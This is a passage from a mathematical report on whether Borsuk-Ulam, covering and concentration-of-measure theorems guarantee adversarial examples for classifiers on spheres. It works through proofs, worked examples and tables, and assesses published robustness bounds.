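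Chen, Ni and colleagues (2018), in *A Topological Regularizer for Classifiers via Persistent Homology*, apply the same idea to ordinary boundaries between two labels. They rate each connected piece of a boundary by the smallest change to the score that would erase it or join it to another piece. In one example, the score is positive for one label and negative for the other, and the boundary includes two closed loops of similar size. The score inside one loop falls to −0.55, so raising it by slightly more than 0.55 would erase that loop. A smaller change would join the loop to another piece of the boundary, because the score never rises above 0.21 along a path between them and could be lowered there. That loop therefore rates 0.21, and the other rates 0.83. Chen and colleagues add a penalty during training to remove pieces of boundary that exist only because of a few data points.

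All these figures are in units of score, so, like Lipschitz constants, they depend on the scale of the scores, which does not affect the labels. We cannot tell from the sizes of the two loops which is easier to remove.

### What an attacker gains from a triple tie

Near a point where three labels tie, a tiny change to the input can produce any of them. An attacker who starts close to such a point can therefore choose which wrong label the classifier gives, for example making it mistake a stop sign for one particular other sign. Triple ties give no extra help to an attacker who would accept any wrong label. They are part of the boundary, so the nearest boundary point is at least as close as the nearest triple tie.

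The labels on the loop barely constrain where in the disc the tie is. We can picture the disc as a rubber sheet with its rim held in place and the scores moving with the sheet. Stretching the sheet can move the tie to any interior point, while the scores remain continuous and the rim keeps its labels. The tie may end up on a data point or in a wide gap between data points.

A limit on steepness makes the attacker's task harder. If each score has Lipschitz constant L, an input with spread s is at least s/(2L) away from every triple tie, by the same argument as in section 1. On the great circle above, with L = 1, this guarantees a distance of at least 0.61 radians, and the true distance is π/2. For a given L, a larger spread around the loop makes the tie harder to remove and also keeps it farther from the inputs on the loop.

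Degree also does not show how many inputs are near a tie. On S^2, the inputs within 0.1 radians of the two ties in the example make up about 0.5 per cent of the sphere. In high dimensions, the share depends on volume, which degree does not measure.

The label changes near a tie need not be errors. Suppose the classifier is right all around the loop. Then the true labels also run 1, 2, 3, and since the argument with small triangles works for any labelling, three true labels must also meet somewhere in the disc. If the classifier's regions match the true ones, its triple tie is where three real classes meet. If the true label is the index of the largest of x_1, x_2 and x_3, the classifier with a = 0.3 does make errors, because its boundaries have moved away from the true ones. But both classifiers have the same winding number on the loop, so we cannot tell from the degree which one makes errors.

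## Borsuk-Ulam theorems: opposite inputs and points where many labels meet

On a whole sphere, ties with opposite signs cancel, so degree alone does not force all the labels to meet. The Borsuk-Ulam theorem does give a result for the whole sphere, by comparing each input x with its antipodal point −x. Every continuous map f from S^n to R^n has f(x) = f(−x) for at least one x. Karol Borsuk published a proof in 1933 and credited the conjecture to Stanisław Ulam. For example, when n = 2, the theorem implies that if temperature and air pressure vary continuously over the Earth's surface, then at any moment two opposite places have the same temperature and pressure.

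### Why some opposite pair must agree

For n = 1, let h(x) = f(x) − f(−x). Moving halfway around the circle from x to −x turns h(x) into −h(x), so h must be zero somewhere on the way. In higher dimensions h has several components, and they all have to be zero at the same input. Taylor (2021), in *Borsuk's Theorem*, derives the general case from the fact that every continuous odd map from S^n to itself has odd degree:

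1. Suppose f(x) and f(−x) differ for every x. Then h is never zero, and it is odd because swapping x and −x reverses its sign.
2. Dividing h by its length gives an odd map from S^n to S^(n−1). Since S^(n−1) is the equator of S^n, this is also a map from S^n to itself that never reaches the poles.
3. No input goes to the north pole, so the degree is zero. Zero is even, which contradicts the fact about odd maps.

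One argument that an odd map has odd degree begins by extending the map to an odd map V on the solid ball. The degree equals the signed count of the zeros of V inside the ball, provided V is invertible near each of them. The centre is a zero because V(0) = −V(0), and it counts +1 or −1. Every other zero p has a partner −p with the same sign, so these zeros add an even number and the total is odd. Taylor points out a gap in one textbook version of this argument, which shifts V by a small constant to make its zeros regular and then restores the symmetry. Restoring the symmetry cancels the shift. Taylor only conjectures a repair, and refers to other books for complete proofs that odd maps have odd degree.

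For S^2 he gives a short proof that avoids the difficulty. Suppose an odd continuous map sends S^2 to the circle. Every loop on S^2 can shrink to a point, so we can describe the map by an angle φ(x) that varies continuously over the whole sphere. Opposite inputs go to opposite points of the circle, so φ(x) − φ(−x) is always an odd multiple of π. This difference also varies continuously, so it is constant. But swapping x and −x reverses its sign, so the constant must be 0, which is not an odd multiple of π.

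The theorem is consistent with the cancellation in section 3. The zeros of h come in antipodal pairs, and the two zeros in each pair have opposite signs, so the signed count is zero. These two zeros cannot cancel each other because they always stay π apart. A zero p can only cancel with a zero q from another pair, and by symmetry −p then cancels with −q, so pairs disappear two at a time. If the zeros are regular, the number of pairs is odd, so one pair is always left over. No continuous change to f can remove this last pair, whereas large enough changes to the scores could remove the triple ties in section 3.

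### From equal probabilities to an attack

A classifier usually converts its k scores into k class probabilities that add up to 1, so k − 1 of them determine the last one. If k − 1 is at most n, the Borsuk-Ulam theorem guarantees that some antipodal pair has exactly the same class probabilities. For example, the colour images from section 1 have 3,072 values, so they lie on S^3071 after scaling to unit length. A classifier with ten labels has nine free probabilities, so the inputs with the same class probabilities as their opposites form a set of dimension at least 3,071 − 9 = 3,062.

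No published paper seems to derive adversarial examples from this theorem. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) traces the existing impossibility proofs for spheres to concentration of measure. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, do use topology, but to compare which inputs are close together for a classifier and for a human observer. The following argument is therefore a reconstruction:

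1. Some pair x and −x gets the same class probabilities, and so the same label.
2. Suppose opposite inputs always have different true labels. Then the classifier is wrong on one of the two.
3. Every continuous classifier with at most n + 1 labels therefore has an adversarial example.

Step 3 does not follow. An adversarial example needs a correctly labelled input nearby, but x and −x are π radians apart, the greatest distance possible on a sphere, and an attacker who can move an input that far can turn it into any other input. The theorem also gives two inputs with the same label, while an attacker wants the label to change. For example, suppose label A has score x_1² and label B has score 1/2. Every antipodal pair then gets the same probabilities, but the two points where x_1 is 1 and −1 are each π/4, or about 0.79, radians from the nearest boundary point.

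The error in step 2 can also be harmless. Let the true label be A where x_1 > 0 and B where x_1 < 0, and let the classifier use x_1 as A's score and 0 as B's. (Where x_1 = 0, the sign of the next non-zero coordinate can determine the true label, so that opposite inputs always have different labels.) The two points of an antipodal pair get the same probabilities only if x_1 = −x_1, so every such pair lies on the true boundary. The classifier is right everywhere else. If no data points have |x_1| < 0.3, every data point is at least 0.30 radians from the boundary. If we tilt the classifier's boundary by 0.1 radians, some pairs with matching probabilities do contain errors away from the true boundary, but the tilt causes these errors.

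Step 2 assumes that opposite inputs x and −x have different labels, but image data do not support this. If all pixel values are at least zero, −x has no positive values and is not an image, so the data contain no antipodal pairs. If engineers subtract an average grey level from the pixels, −x is roughly the photographic negative of x. A negative of a cat still shows a cat, so the true labels need not differ.

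### Closer pairs, and classifiers with a symmetry

A theorem by Heinz Hopf answers the objection about distance. *Neighboring mapping points theorem* (2018) states the version for the sphere, which says that for any continuous map f from S^n to R^n and any straight-line distance from 0 to 2, there are two points x and y that distance apart with f(x) = f(y). *Hopf-type theorems for convex surfaces* (2025) gives the version for any compact Riemannian manifold (a closed smooth shape with a notion of length), where a path of the chosen length that is locally as short as possible joins x and y. The ten-label image classifier therefore has two inputs exactly 0.01 apart with identical probabilities. But these inputs also have the same label, and we want a robust classifier to treat such similar inputs alike.

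Shirokov, Malyutin and Volkova (2026) prove in *Borsuk-Ulam Type Theorems and Mountain Climbing Problem* that the pairs of points with equal values include a connected family that runs from a pair of distant points to a pair of identical points. In their example, two travellers start at opposite places on Earth with the same temperature and pressure. They can walk until they meet while keeping the temperature and pressure at their two locations arbitrarily close. For a classifier, this means that two opposite inputs can change gradually into the same input while their class probabilities stay almost equal.

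The theorem does force a tie if the classifier is symmetric. Suppose the score map is odd, as it is for a network with no constant terms that applies the odd function tanh between layers. The centred scores g from section 3 are then also odd, and only k − 1 of them can vary freely. If k is at most n + 1, some x has g(x) = g(−x) = −g(x), so g(x) = 0 and all k labels tie. For example, such a network with ten labels on S^3071 has a ten-way tie. The scores must be continuous, because a discontinuous odd map can skip zero. This result does not cover most networks, which have constant terms or use functions that are not odd. Even when the tie exists, the theorem does not limit how far it is from the data.

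### With few labels, some region contains opposite points

In 1930 Lazar Lyusternik and Lev Schnirelmann published a version of the theorem for sets instead of maps. If n + 1 closed sets cover S^n, at least one of them contains an antipodal pair. Steinlein, in *Lyusternik-Shnirel'man-Borsuk covering theorem*, notes that n + 1 is optimal, so n + 2 closed sets can cover S^n without any of them containing an antipodal pair.

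The proof applies the Borsuk-Ulam theorem to the function f that lists the distances from x to the first n sets. The theorem gives a point x with f(x) = f(−x). If the distance to one of these sets is zero, both x and −x belong to that set, because a closed set contains every point at distance zero from it. If none of the distances is zero, neither point is in any of the first n sets, so both are in the last one.

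To apply this to a classifier, let the *closed region* of a label be its decision region plus every point with inputs of that label arbitrarily close to it. Two closed regions can overlap, but only on a decision boundary. If the classifier has at most n + 1 labels, some closed region contains an antipodal pair.

All the examples on S^2 with three or fewer labels satisfy this. With two hemispheres, both closed regions contain the equator. With two caps and a band around the equator, the band contains opposite points. With the scores x_1, x_2 and x_3, each closed segment contains both ends of the axis.

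The theorem also applies to the true labels. Suppose there are at most n + 1 classes and opposite inputs always belong to different ones. Some class still has a closed region that contains both x and −x. At most one of them belongs to the class, so the other lies on the true boundary. Step 2 of the reconstructed argument can therefore hold on the whole sphere only if some opposite inputs are not cleanly separated in the task itself.

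### Many labels at one point

The result closest to a positive answer assumes the opposite, that no closed region contains an antipodal pair. *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* (Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues, 2023) considers finitely many sets that cover S^n, either all open or all closed, with no antipodal pair in any of them. The paper proves that some point lies in at least ⌈(n + 3)/2⌉ of the sets, where the brackets mean rounding up, and that this bound is sharp in every dimension. A 1952 theorem by Ky Fan already gave ⌈(n + 2)/2⌉, which is 2 on S^2, where the newer bound is 3.

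| Sphere | Fewest labels for which the assumption can hold | Labels that must then meet at one point |
|---|---|---|
| S^1 | 3 | 2 |
| S^2 | 4 | 3 |
| S^8 | 10 | 6 |
| S^100 | 102 | 52 |
| S^3071 | 3,073 | 1,537 |

For open sets A_1 to A_m, the proof runs as follows:

1. Let g_i(x) be the distance from x to the outside of A_i, which is positive inside A_i and zero elsewhere. Divide these numbers by their sum. Like class probabilities, they are then at least zero and add up to 1.
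2. Suppose no point lies in more than ℓ of the sets. Then at most ℓ of the numbers are non-zero at any input, so the values of g lie in a shape of dimension at most ℓ − 1. For ℓ = 2 this shape is a network of line segments, and for ℓ = 3 it consists of triangles.
3. Every x lies in some A_i that does not contain −x. So g_i is positive at x and zero at −x, and g never takes the same value at opposite inputs.
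4. Jaworowski proved in 2000 that a continuous map from S^n to a shape of this kind with dimension d must take the same value at some antipodal pair if 2d ≤ n. So 2(ℓ − 1) is at least n + 1, and ℓ is at least (n + 3)/2.

The bound is only about half the dimension because a shape of dimension d may need up to 2d + 1 dimensions to fit into Euclidean space without crossing itself. For instance, some networks of line segments cannot be drawn in a plane without crossings. The ordinary Borsuk-Ulam theorem would cover only the case 2d + 1 ≤ n, while Jaworowski's theorem also covers n = 2d.

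A classifier's regions are closed, but we can enlarge each one to an open set by adding all the points less than some small η away from it. Because there are finitely many regions, we can choose η small enough that no enlarged region contains an antipodal pair and that a group of enlarged regions shares a point only if the original closed regions do. If a group of closed regions has no common point, every input is at least some fixed distance from one of them, so η only has to stay below that distance. The result for open sets then gives a point in at least ⌈(n + 3)/2⌉ enlarged regions, so at least that many closed regions also share a point, though perhaps a different one.

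Inputs with each of these labels occur arbitrarily close to the shared point, so the point is on the decision boundary. The argument uses only the regions, so it does not need continuous scores.

The previous bound requires closed regions. When open and closed sets occur together, the sharp bound is about half as large. Chase and colleagues divide the circle into two open half circles and the two points between them. None of these four sets contains an antipodal pair, and no point lies in more than one of them. If we close the half circles, each gains both end points, which are opposite each other, so the example no longer satisfies the assumption that no set contains an antipodal pair.

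In learning theory, Chase and colleagues use these methods to prove limits on how consistently an algorithm can learn the same classifier from fresh samples. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) proves such limits for linear classifiers with a margin. *On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine, 2024) uses the same methods to bound the number of dimensions needed to turn a classification task into a convex optimisation problem.

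### Four labels on an ordinary sphere

The smallest case on S^2 uses a regular tetrahedron. Let v_1, v_2, v_3 and v_4 be the unit vectors (1, 1, 1)/√3, (1, −1, −1)/√3, (−1, 1, −1)/√3 and (−1, −1, 1)/√3, which point to the tetrahedron's corners. Label i gets the dot product v_i·x as its score, so each input x receives the label of the nearest corner. The four label regions are equal curved triangles.

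No closed region contains an antipodal pair. If label i had the highest score, perhaps tied, at both x and −x, it would also have the lowest score at x, because every score changes sign from x to −x. All four scores at x would then be equal. Since they add up to zero, each would be zero, which is impossible because no point of the sphere is perpendicular to all four vectors.

By the theorem, at least three labels must meet somewhere. Labels 1, 2 and 3 meet at −v_4, where each scores 1/3 and label 4 scores −1. The only other points where three labels meet are −v_1, −v_2 and −v_3. The four labels never all meet at one point, so the bound of three is exact here. Since these scores are odd, the example also shows that an odd score map need not have a tie between all labels when k = n + 2.

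The two caps and the band had no point where three labels met because the band contained opposite points. Suppose we divide the band into three equal pieces, with cuts running from north to south, and give each piece its own label. The classifier then has five labels, and none of its closed regions contains a pair of opposite points. Three labels meet at both ends of every cut, where two pieces of the band touch a cap.

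In the tetrahedral example, the centre of each region is 0.96 radians from the nearest boundary point and 1.23 radians from the nearest point where three regions meet. About 1 per cent of the sphere lies within 0.1 radians of one of these triple points, and about 18 per cent lies within 0.1 radians of the boundary. If the true label of each input is its nearest corner, the classifier makes no errors away from ties, and it has no adversarial examples in the strict sense.

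### When a classifier has enough labels

The theorem of Chase and colleagues assumes that no closed region contains an antipodal pair. By the Lusternik-Schnirelmann theorem, this is possible on S^n only with at least n + 2 labels. Ten labels are enough only up to S^8, whose points have nine coordinates. A classifier for the images on S^3071 would need 3,073 labels, so the theorem does not apply to one with ten labels.

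Such a classifier can also have no point where three labels meet. For example, it can cut S^3071 into ten bands according to the value of x_1 and give each band its own label. Only neighbouring bands touch, so at most two labels meet at any point. Continuous scores can produce these bands. For example, if the interval from −1 to 1 is split into ten equal parts, one for each label, a label's score can be the negative distance from x_1 to the middle of its part.

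Systems that sort embeddings into many categories can have enough labels for the theorem to apply. Suppose a face-recognition system turns each photograph into a unit vector of 512 numbers and assigns it to the nearest of 10,000 reference vectors, one per person. The embeddings lie on S^511, so 513 labels are enough. By the same argument as for the tetrahedron, a closed region could contain opposite points only if all 10,000 reference vectors lay on a single flat slice of the sphere. Otherwise, by the theorem, at least 257 people's regions meet at some point on the sphere.

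Elementary geometry gives a higher number in this case. The reference vectors are the corners of a flat-faced solid in 512 dimensions, and each face has at least 512 corners. In the outward direction perpendicular to a face, all of its corners tie for the highest score, so at least 512 people's regions meet there. The theorem of Chase and colleagues is weaker here, but it also covers regions of any other shape, such as those of a deep network with curved boundaries.

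An attacker with an input near such a meeting point could make the system confuse one person with any of hundreds of others. But the point may be far from every embedding of a real photograph. In the S^100 version of the tetrahedral example, which has 102 labels, the points where 101 labels meet are 1.56 radians from the nearest region centre, while the boundary between two labels comes within 0.79 radians of one. The theorem also gives no lower bound on the share of inputs near a meeting point, unlike the waist theorem in section 5, which gives a lower bound on the volume around a set on which a continuous map is constant.

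## Volume theorems: how much of a sphere lies near a boundary

On S^2, about 10 per cent of the sphere lies within 0.1 radians of the equator. On S^3071, the sphere that holds the colour images from section 1, all but about 3 parts in 100 million of the sphere lies that close to the equator. Topology does not distinguish these cases, because the two equators divide their spheres in the same way, but theorems about volume do. These theorems apply to every boundary between regions that are not extremely small.

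### Concentration of measure

The latitude of an input is its angle θ from the equator x_1 = 0. On S^n, the inputs at latitude θ form a smaller sphere of radius cos θ with n − 1 dimensions, so its volume is proportional to cos^(n−1) θ. On S^2 this smaller sphere is a circle, and at θ = 0.1 it is only half a per cent shorter than the equator. On S^3071 the exponent is 3,070, and the smaller sphere at θ = 0.1 has about two ten-millionths of the equator's volume.

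For small θ, cos θ is close to exp(−θ²/2), so the volume of the slices falls off roughly as exp(−nθ²/2). This is a normal curve with standard deviation 1/√n, or about 0.018 radians on S^3071. A distance of 0.02 is 1.11 standard deviations, so about 73 per cent of the sphere lies within 0.02 of the equator.

The isoperimetric inequality extends this calculation to regions of any shape. Let A be any subset of S^n with a well-defined volume (a measurable set), and let C be a cap with the same volume. Then for every ε, the ε-neighbourhood of A has at least as much volume as the ε-neighbourhood of C. Shafahi and colleagues credit the version for half-spheres to Lévy and Pellegrino (1951).

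One proof transforms A into a cap step by step. Each step uses a great subsphere as a mirror, with one side chosen as the preferred side. Every point of A on the other side is replaced by its mirror image, unless A already contains that image. This keeps the volume of A the same and does not increase the volume of its ε-neighbourhood. With suitable mirrors, repeated steps bring the set arbitrarily close to a cap, so the ε-neighbourhood of the original set has at least as much volume as that of a cap of the same volume as A.

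A half-sphere is a cap, and its ε-neighbourhood leaves out only the inputs more than ε beyond the equator. A smaller cap has its edge further from the equator, but its neighbourhood also grows quickly as ε increases. The table gives the smallest share of S^3071 that can lie within ε of a region of a given size, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Share of the sphere that the region holds | Within 0.02 | Within 0.05 | Within 0.1 |
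|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 87% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 43% | 93% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 11% | 67% | 99.9% |
| One millionth | 0.01% | 2.4% | 78% |

If a label covers 1 per cent of the sphere, nearly every input is within 0.1 radians of a point with that label. Even if the label covers only a millionth of the sphere, most inputs are that close.

On S^3071, a cap can be wide and still hold very little of the volume. A cap that holds a millionth of the sphere has an angular radius of about 1.49 radians, only 0.09 less than a half-sphere. A cap of radius 1 looks large on a globe, but on S^3071 it holds less than one part in 10^230, and widening it by 0.1 only raises that to less than one part in 10^150. This is why the small caps in section 2 put so few inputs at risk. Concentration starts to matter once a region holds more than about 15 billionths of the sphere. At that size, a cap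 and the points within 0.1 of it cover half the sphere.

### The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues

Shafahi and colleagues apply the half-sphere case to classification. In their setting, a task has any finite number of classes, and each class has its own probability density on S^n. The classifier can be any division of the sphere into measurable regions, one for each label. Choose a class c whose label covers at most half of the sphere, and let V be the density bound of that class, which must be finite. If we draw a random input from class c, then with probability at least

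1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−nε²/2)

the classifier either gets this input wrong or gives a label other than c to some input within ε of it.

The proof has four steps:

1. Let R be the region with label c. Since R covers at most half of the sphere, the inputs with other labels cover at least half.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-neighbourhood of these other inputs is at least as large as that of a half-sphere. It therefore leaves out at most √(π/8) · exp(−nε²/2) of the sphere.
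3. Call an input safe if it has label c and no input within ε has another label. The safe inputs are exactly those that the neighbourhood leaves out.
4. The density of class c is nowhere more than V times the uniform density. The probability that a random input from the class is safe is therefore at most V times the volume of the safe set.

This argument doesn't require continuity. Step 2 works for any measurable set, so the regions can consist of many scattered pieces, and the scores can be discontinuous or not exist at all. Scattering a region tends to make the classifier more vulnerable, because a cap has the smallest neighbourhood of any set with the same volume.

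Scores that change slowly do not help either. Suppose two labels each cover half of S^3071. Then at least 95 per cent of inputs lie within 0.036 radians of a point with the other label. If the score difference s has Lipschitz constant L, then s is at most 0.036·L at each of these inputs, so the distance s/L guaranteed in section 1 is at most 0.036 radians.

The density bound is the hypothesis that does the most work. On S^3071, the following distances are enough for the theorem to guarantee that at least 90 per cent of a class is either misclassified or vulnerable:

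| Density bound V | Distance ε in radians | In degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.041 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.075 | 4.3 |
| 1 million | 0.101 | 5.8 |
| 10^100 | 0.389 | 22 |

The distance grows only with the square root of the logarithm of V, so the theorem remains useful for classes considerably more concentrated than the uniform distribution. But in 3,071 dimensions a density bound can easily be extremely large, and for data on a lower-dimensional surface it is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

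The theorem also counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier that gives label A to the whole sphere therefore satisfies it by misclassifying every input of class B, even though it has no vulnerable points. To bound the vulnerable share of a class, we subtract the error rate. If the classifier is right on 95 per cent of a class and at most 1 per cent of the class is safe, then at least 94 per cent of the class is both correctly labelled and vulnerable.

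The condition that the label covers at most half of the sphere is a mild restriction, since at most one label can fail it. If one label covers 99 per cent of the sphere, the others together cover 1 per cent, and by the first table 99.9 per cent of the sphere is still within 0.1 of the region they cover.

Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for the cube of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If U is the density bound relative to the uniform distribution on the cube, and ε is a Euclidean distance, the guarantee becomes 1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε). The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the guarantee is 99.97 per cent, and a step of length 1 is less than 4 per cent of the length of the image in section 1. The vulnerable share was also independent of resolution for the classifier in section 2, whose output depends only on whether the first pixel exceeds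 1/2. But an image's length grows as pixels are added, so a fixed ε becomes a smaller fraction of that length.

The cube theorem is much weaker if the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε. They note this weakness, and the same classifier explains it. The attacker still has to move the first pixel past 1/2, and changing the other pixels doesn't help. With ε = 0.03, only 6 per cent of the cube is vulnerable, so no theorem that covers every classifier with two equal regions can guarantee more than that.

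### From a nearby label to a nearby error

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues establishes the proximity claim for data that fill the sphere, but not the error claim. For example, if the two true classes are half-spheres of S^3071 and the classifier matches them exactly, about 99.4 per cent of evenly spread data lie within 0.05 radians of the boundary. Yet none of these points has an adversarial example in the strict sense, as with the exact classifier on the circle in section 1.

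Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, instead apply concentration to the error region, the set of inputs where the classifier's label differs from the true one. Their theorem covers any space with a distance and a probability distribution in which every set of probability one half has most of the space close to it. If a classifier on such a space has a non-negligible error rate, most inputs lie close to an error.

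An error region may hold far less than half of the space, so the proof uses concentration twice. Take an error region E that holds 1 per cent of S^3071:

1. Every set that holds at least half of the sphere has more than 99 per cent of the sphere within 0.052 radians of it, by the bound in step 2 of the previous proof.
2. If less than half of the sphere were within 0.052 of E, the remaining inputs would hold more than half. By step 1, some point of E would then lie within 0.052 of one of these inputs, which contradicts how we chose them.
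3. So at least half of the sphere is within 0.052 of E. Another 0.048 then reaches at least 98.2 per cent of it.

The isoperimetric inequality gives 99.9 per cent for the same total distance of 0.1. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem has weaker constants, but it also holds where nobody knows which sets have the smallest neighbourhoods. In one of their examples, inputs consist of n independent parts, and the distance between two inputs is the number of parts that differ. An attacker can usually reach an error by changing a number of parts proportional to √n. The parts can be discrete symbols, so the result applies even where continuity has no meaning.

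These theorems use the error-region definition from section 1, so x' may belong to a different true class from x. We can meet the strict definition by applying concentration to the errors within one class. Suppose class A covers half of S^3071, the data are spread evenly over the sphere, and the part of A that the classifier gets wrong covers 1 per cent of the sphere. All but about 0.07 per cent of the sphere is then within 0.1 radians of these errors. Even if the exceptions are all in A, they make up only about 0.13 per cent of it. Nearly every correctly classified input in A therefore has an adversarial example in the strict sense, with the same true label, within 0.1 radians.

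This is the strongest positive answer to this report's question that volume arguments support. It assumes that the data fill the sphere and that the classifier makes errors at an ordinary rate. To keep even half of the sphere more than 0.1 radians from every error, the classifier would have to be wrong on less than about 15 billionths of the sphere, with all the errors in a single cap.

This argument uses the density bound twice. If V = 1,000 and the classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of a class, the errors may cover as little as a hundred-thousandth of the sphere, and the inputs far from them may have up to 1,000 times as much probability as volume. The distance needed to guarantee that 90 per cent of the class is near an error therefore rises to about 0.14 radians.

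Dohmatob (2019), in *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, assumes that the distribution of a single class has a "blow-up" property with some constant c, instead of comparing it with the uniform distribution. If the classifier mislabels a share p of the class, and ε is at least r = √(2c · ln(1/p)), then at least 1 − exp(−(ε − r)²/(2c)) of the class is within ε of a mislabelled input. Standard Gaussian distributions have this property with c = 1 in every dimension. With 3,072 coordinates, the typical length of a Gaussian input is 55.4. If the error rate is 1 per cent, r is about 3.0, and the bound at ε = 5.54, a tenth of the typical length, is about 96 per cent.

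A standard Gaussian on a flat 50-dimensional subspace has no density in the full space, but it still has the blow-up property with c = 1, so the theorem applies. But a typical sample has length only about 7, so a step of 5.54 is most of that length. Concentration arguments can still apply when the density bound is infinite, but the relevant dimension is that of the data rather than that of the input space.

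These arguments guarantee nothing about a classifier that makes no errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes bounds that start from a classifier's test error from bounds that hold for every classifier on a given task. The second kind comes from the overlap between classes after an attack. If an attacker can turn an input of class A and an input of class B into the same altered input, no classifier can classify both correctly. These bounds depend on how close together the classes are, and they guarantee nothing if the gap between classes is wide enough.

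### Smooth generators and random weights

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the density bound with an assumption about where images come from. A generator g turns d independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution into an image, as some neural networks do. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L, so that moving the random numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. Any classifier of the images also divides the space of random numbers into regions, one for each class. By an isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian distributions, most of that space is close to another region. A short step in that space is therefore enough to change the class of most generated images, and the Lipschitz bound limits how far the image moves.

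With two equally common labels, at least 68 per cent of images are within L of an image with the other label, and at least 95 per cent are within 2L. With ten equally common labels, at least 89 per cent are within L of an image with a different label, because smaller regions have a larger share of their volume near the edge. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length is at least √(d − 1). If L = 1, then 2L is at most about a fifth of the average length when d = 100, and about 2 per cent when d = 10,000.

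This theorem allows the images to lie on a thin surface in the space of all pixel values, where the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues fails. The altered images also come from the generator, so they are as realistic as the originals. A classifier can limit the advantage of using unrealistic images by first replacing each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce. If an attacker moves a generated image by r, the nearest generated image to the result is at most 2r from the original. Leaving the surface can therefore reduce the distance an attacker needs by at most half.

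The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, so it also applies to a person naming the object in a picture, if we treat that person as a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, then no smooth generator with many random inputs can describe natural images. This conclusion is sensible because the theorem rules out a combination of assumptions, and robust observers would count against the one about the data.

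Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, needs no assumption about the data, because the randomness is in the network's weights. In the simplest version, the network's activation functions are odd and its first layer has random weights with no preferred direction. Randomly rotating the input then gives the same distribution of outputs as redrawing these weights, so a fixed input behaves like a random choice from all its rotated versions. Opposite inputs get opposite outputs, so positive and negative outputs are equally common among these versions. By an isoperimetric inequality for rotations, most of the versions are therefore close to one whose output has the other sign.

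For a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, his bound gives a probability of at least 90 per cent that either the output is exactly zero or a change of about 18 per cent of the input's length flips the output's sign. He also proves a version for convolutional networks with the common ReLU activation, which is not odd, provided the number of layers stays fixed as the number of inputs grows. These networks are untrained, so a sign flip does not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Training fits the weights to the data, which breaks the symmetry between rotating the input and redrawing the weights.

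Whether these theorems explain attacks on real systems is a separate question. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether images form a concentrated space. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, presents the bound for spheres, asks whether it explains adversarial examples in practice and answers "likely not by itself". Zhao's reasons are that real images do not spread evenly over a sphere, that they may lie near a lower-dimensional surface, and that human perception does not follow a simple distance between pixel values. This judgement seems right, because the first two reasons undermine the density bound, and without a replacement for it the theorem for spheres gives no number.

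### Gromov's waist theorem

Mikhail Gromov's waist theorem, published in 2003, again uses continuity and connects topology to volume. Let f be a continuous map from S^n to R^m with m ≤ n. A *level set* of f is the set of all inputs that f sends to one particular value. By the theorem, the ε-neighbourhood of some level set is at least as large as the ε-neighbourhood of an equatorial S^(n−m), the part of the sphere where m of the coordinates are zero. The same level set works for every ε.

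For m = 1, this follows from the isoperimetric inequality. Let f be g, the difference between two scores, and let M be its median, so that g ≤ M on at least half of the sphere and g ≥ M on at least half. If g(x) > M and some input within ε of x has g ≤ M, then by continuity the arc between them contains an input with g = M, so x is within ε of the level set g = M. Inputs with g > M that are more than ε from the level set must therefore lie outside the ε-neighbourhood of the set where g ≤ M. By the isoperimetric inequality, their share of the sphere is at most the share that lies more than ε from a half-sphere. The same bound holds for inputs with g < M, so at least as much of the sphere is within ε of the level set as is within ε of the equator.

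This argument fails without continuity. A discontinuous function can give every input a different value, so that each level set is a single point with a tiny neighbourhood.

For larger m the proof needs topology. Memarian (2009), in *On Gromov's Waist of the Sphere Theorem*, fills gaps in Gromov's original argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Cut the sphere in two, cut each piece in two again, and continue until there are 2^i convex pieces.
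2. A generalisation of the Borsuk-Ulam theorem shows that some choice of cuts gives all the pieces equal volume and gives f the same value at all their centres. With a single cut and the ordinary centres, this is the Borsuk-Ulam theorem for two half-spheres.
3. As i grows, the cuts can make the pieces so thin that each is close to a convex set of at most m dimensions. Within each thin piece, the inputs near a suitably chosen centre take up at least as large a share as the neighbourhood of S^(n−m) does in the whole sphere.
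4. In the limit, the centres lie on one level set, and adding up the pieces gives the bound.

Memarian also presents the Borsuk-Ulam theorem as the special case m = n with ε = π/2. There the waist theorem gives a level set whose neighbourhood covers the whole sphere, and Memarian infers that the level set must contain two opposite points. The Borsuk-Ulam theorem is true, but it does not follow from that covering alone. If three points are spaced evenly around the equator of S^2, every input is within π/2 of one of them, yet no two of them are opposite.

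For a classifier with k labels, the k − 1 independent score differences form a continuous map to R^(k−1). With ten labels on S^3071, m = 9, so the comparison is with S^3062. The distance from a random input to S^3062 depends on nine coordinates, each typically about 0.018 in size, so it is usually about 0.018·√9, or 0.05 radians. At least half of the sphere therefore lies within about 0.05 radians of a single level set, on which all nine score differences are constant.

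That level set need not be a tie. In section 3, the scores x_3, 1/2 and −x_3 divided S^2 into two caps and a band. The score differences depend only on x_3, so the equator belongs to a single level set, and its neighbourhoods are large enough for the theorem. But label 2 leads by 1/2 on the equator, which runs through the middle of the band. All the inputs on a level set have the same label, so a large level set doesn't help an attacker unless it is a tie.

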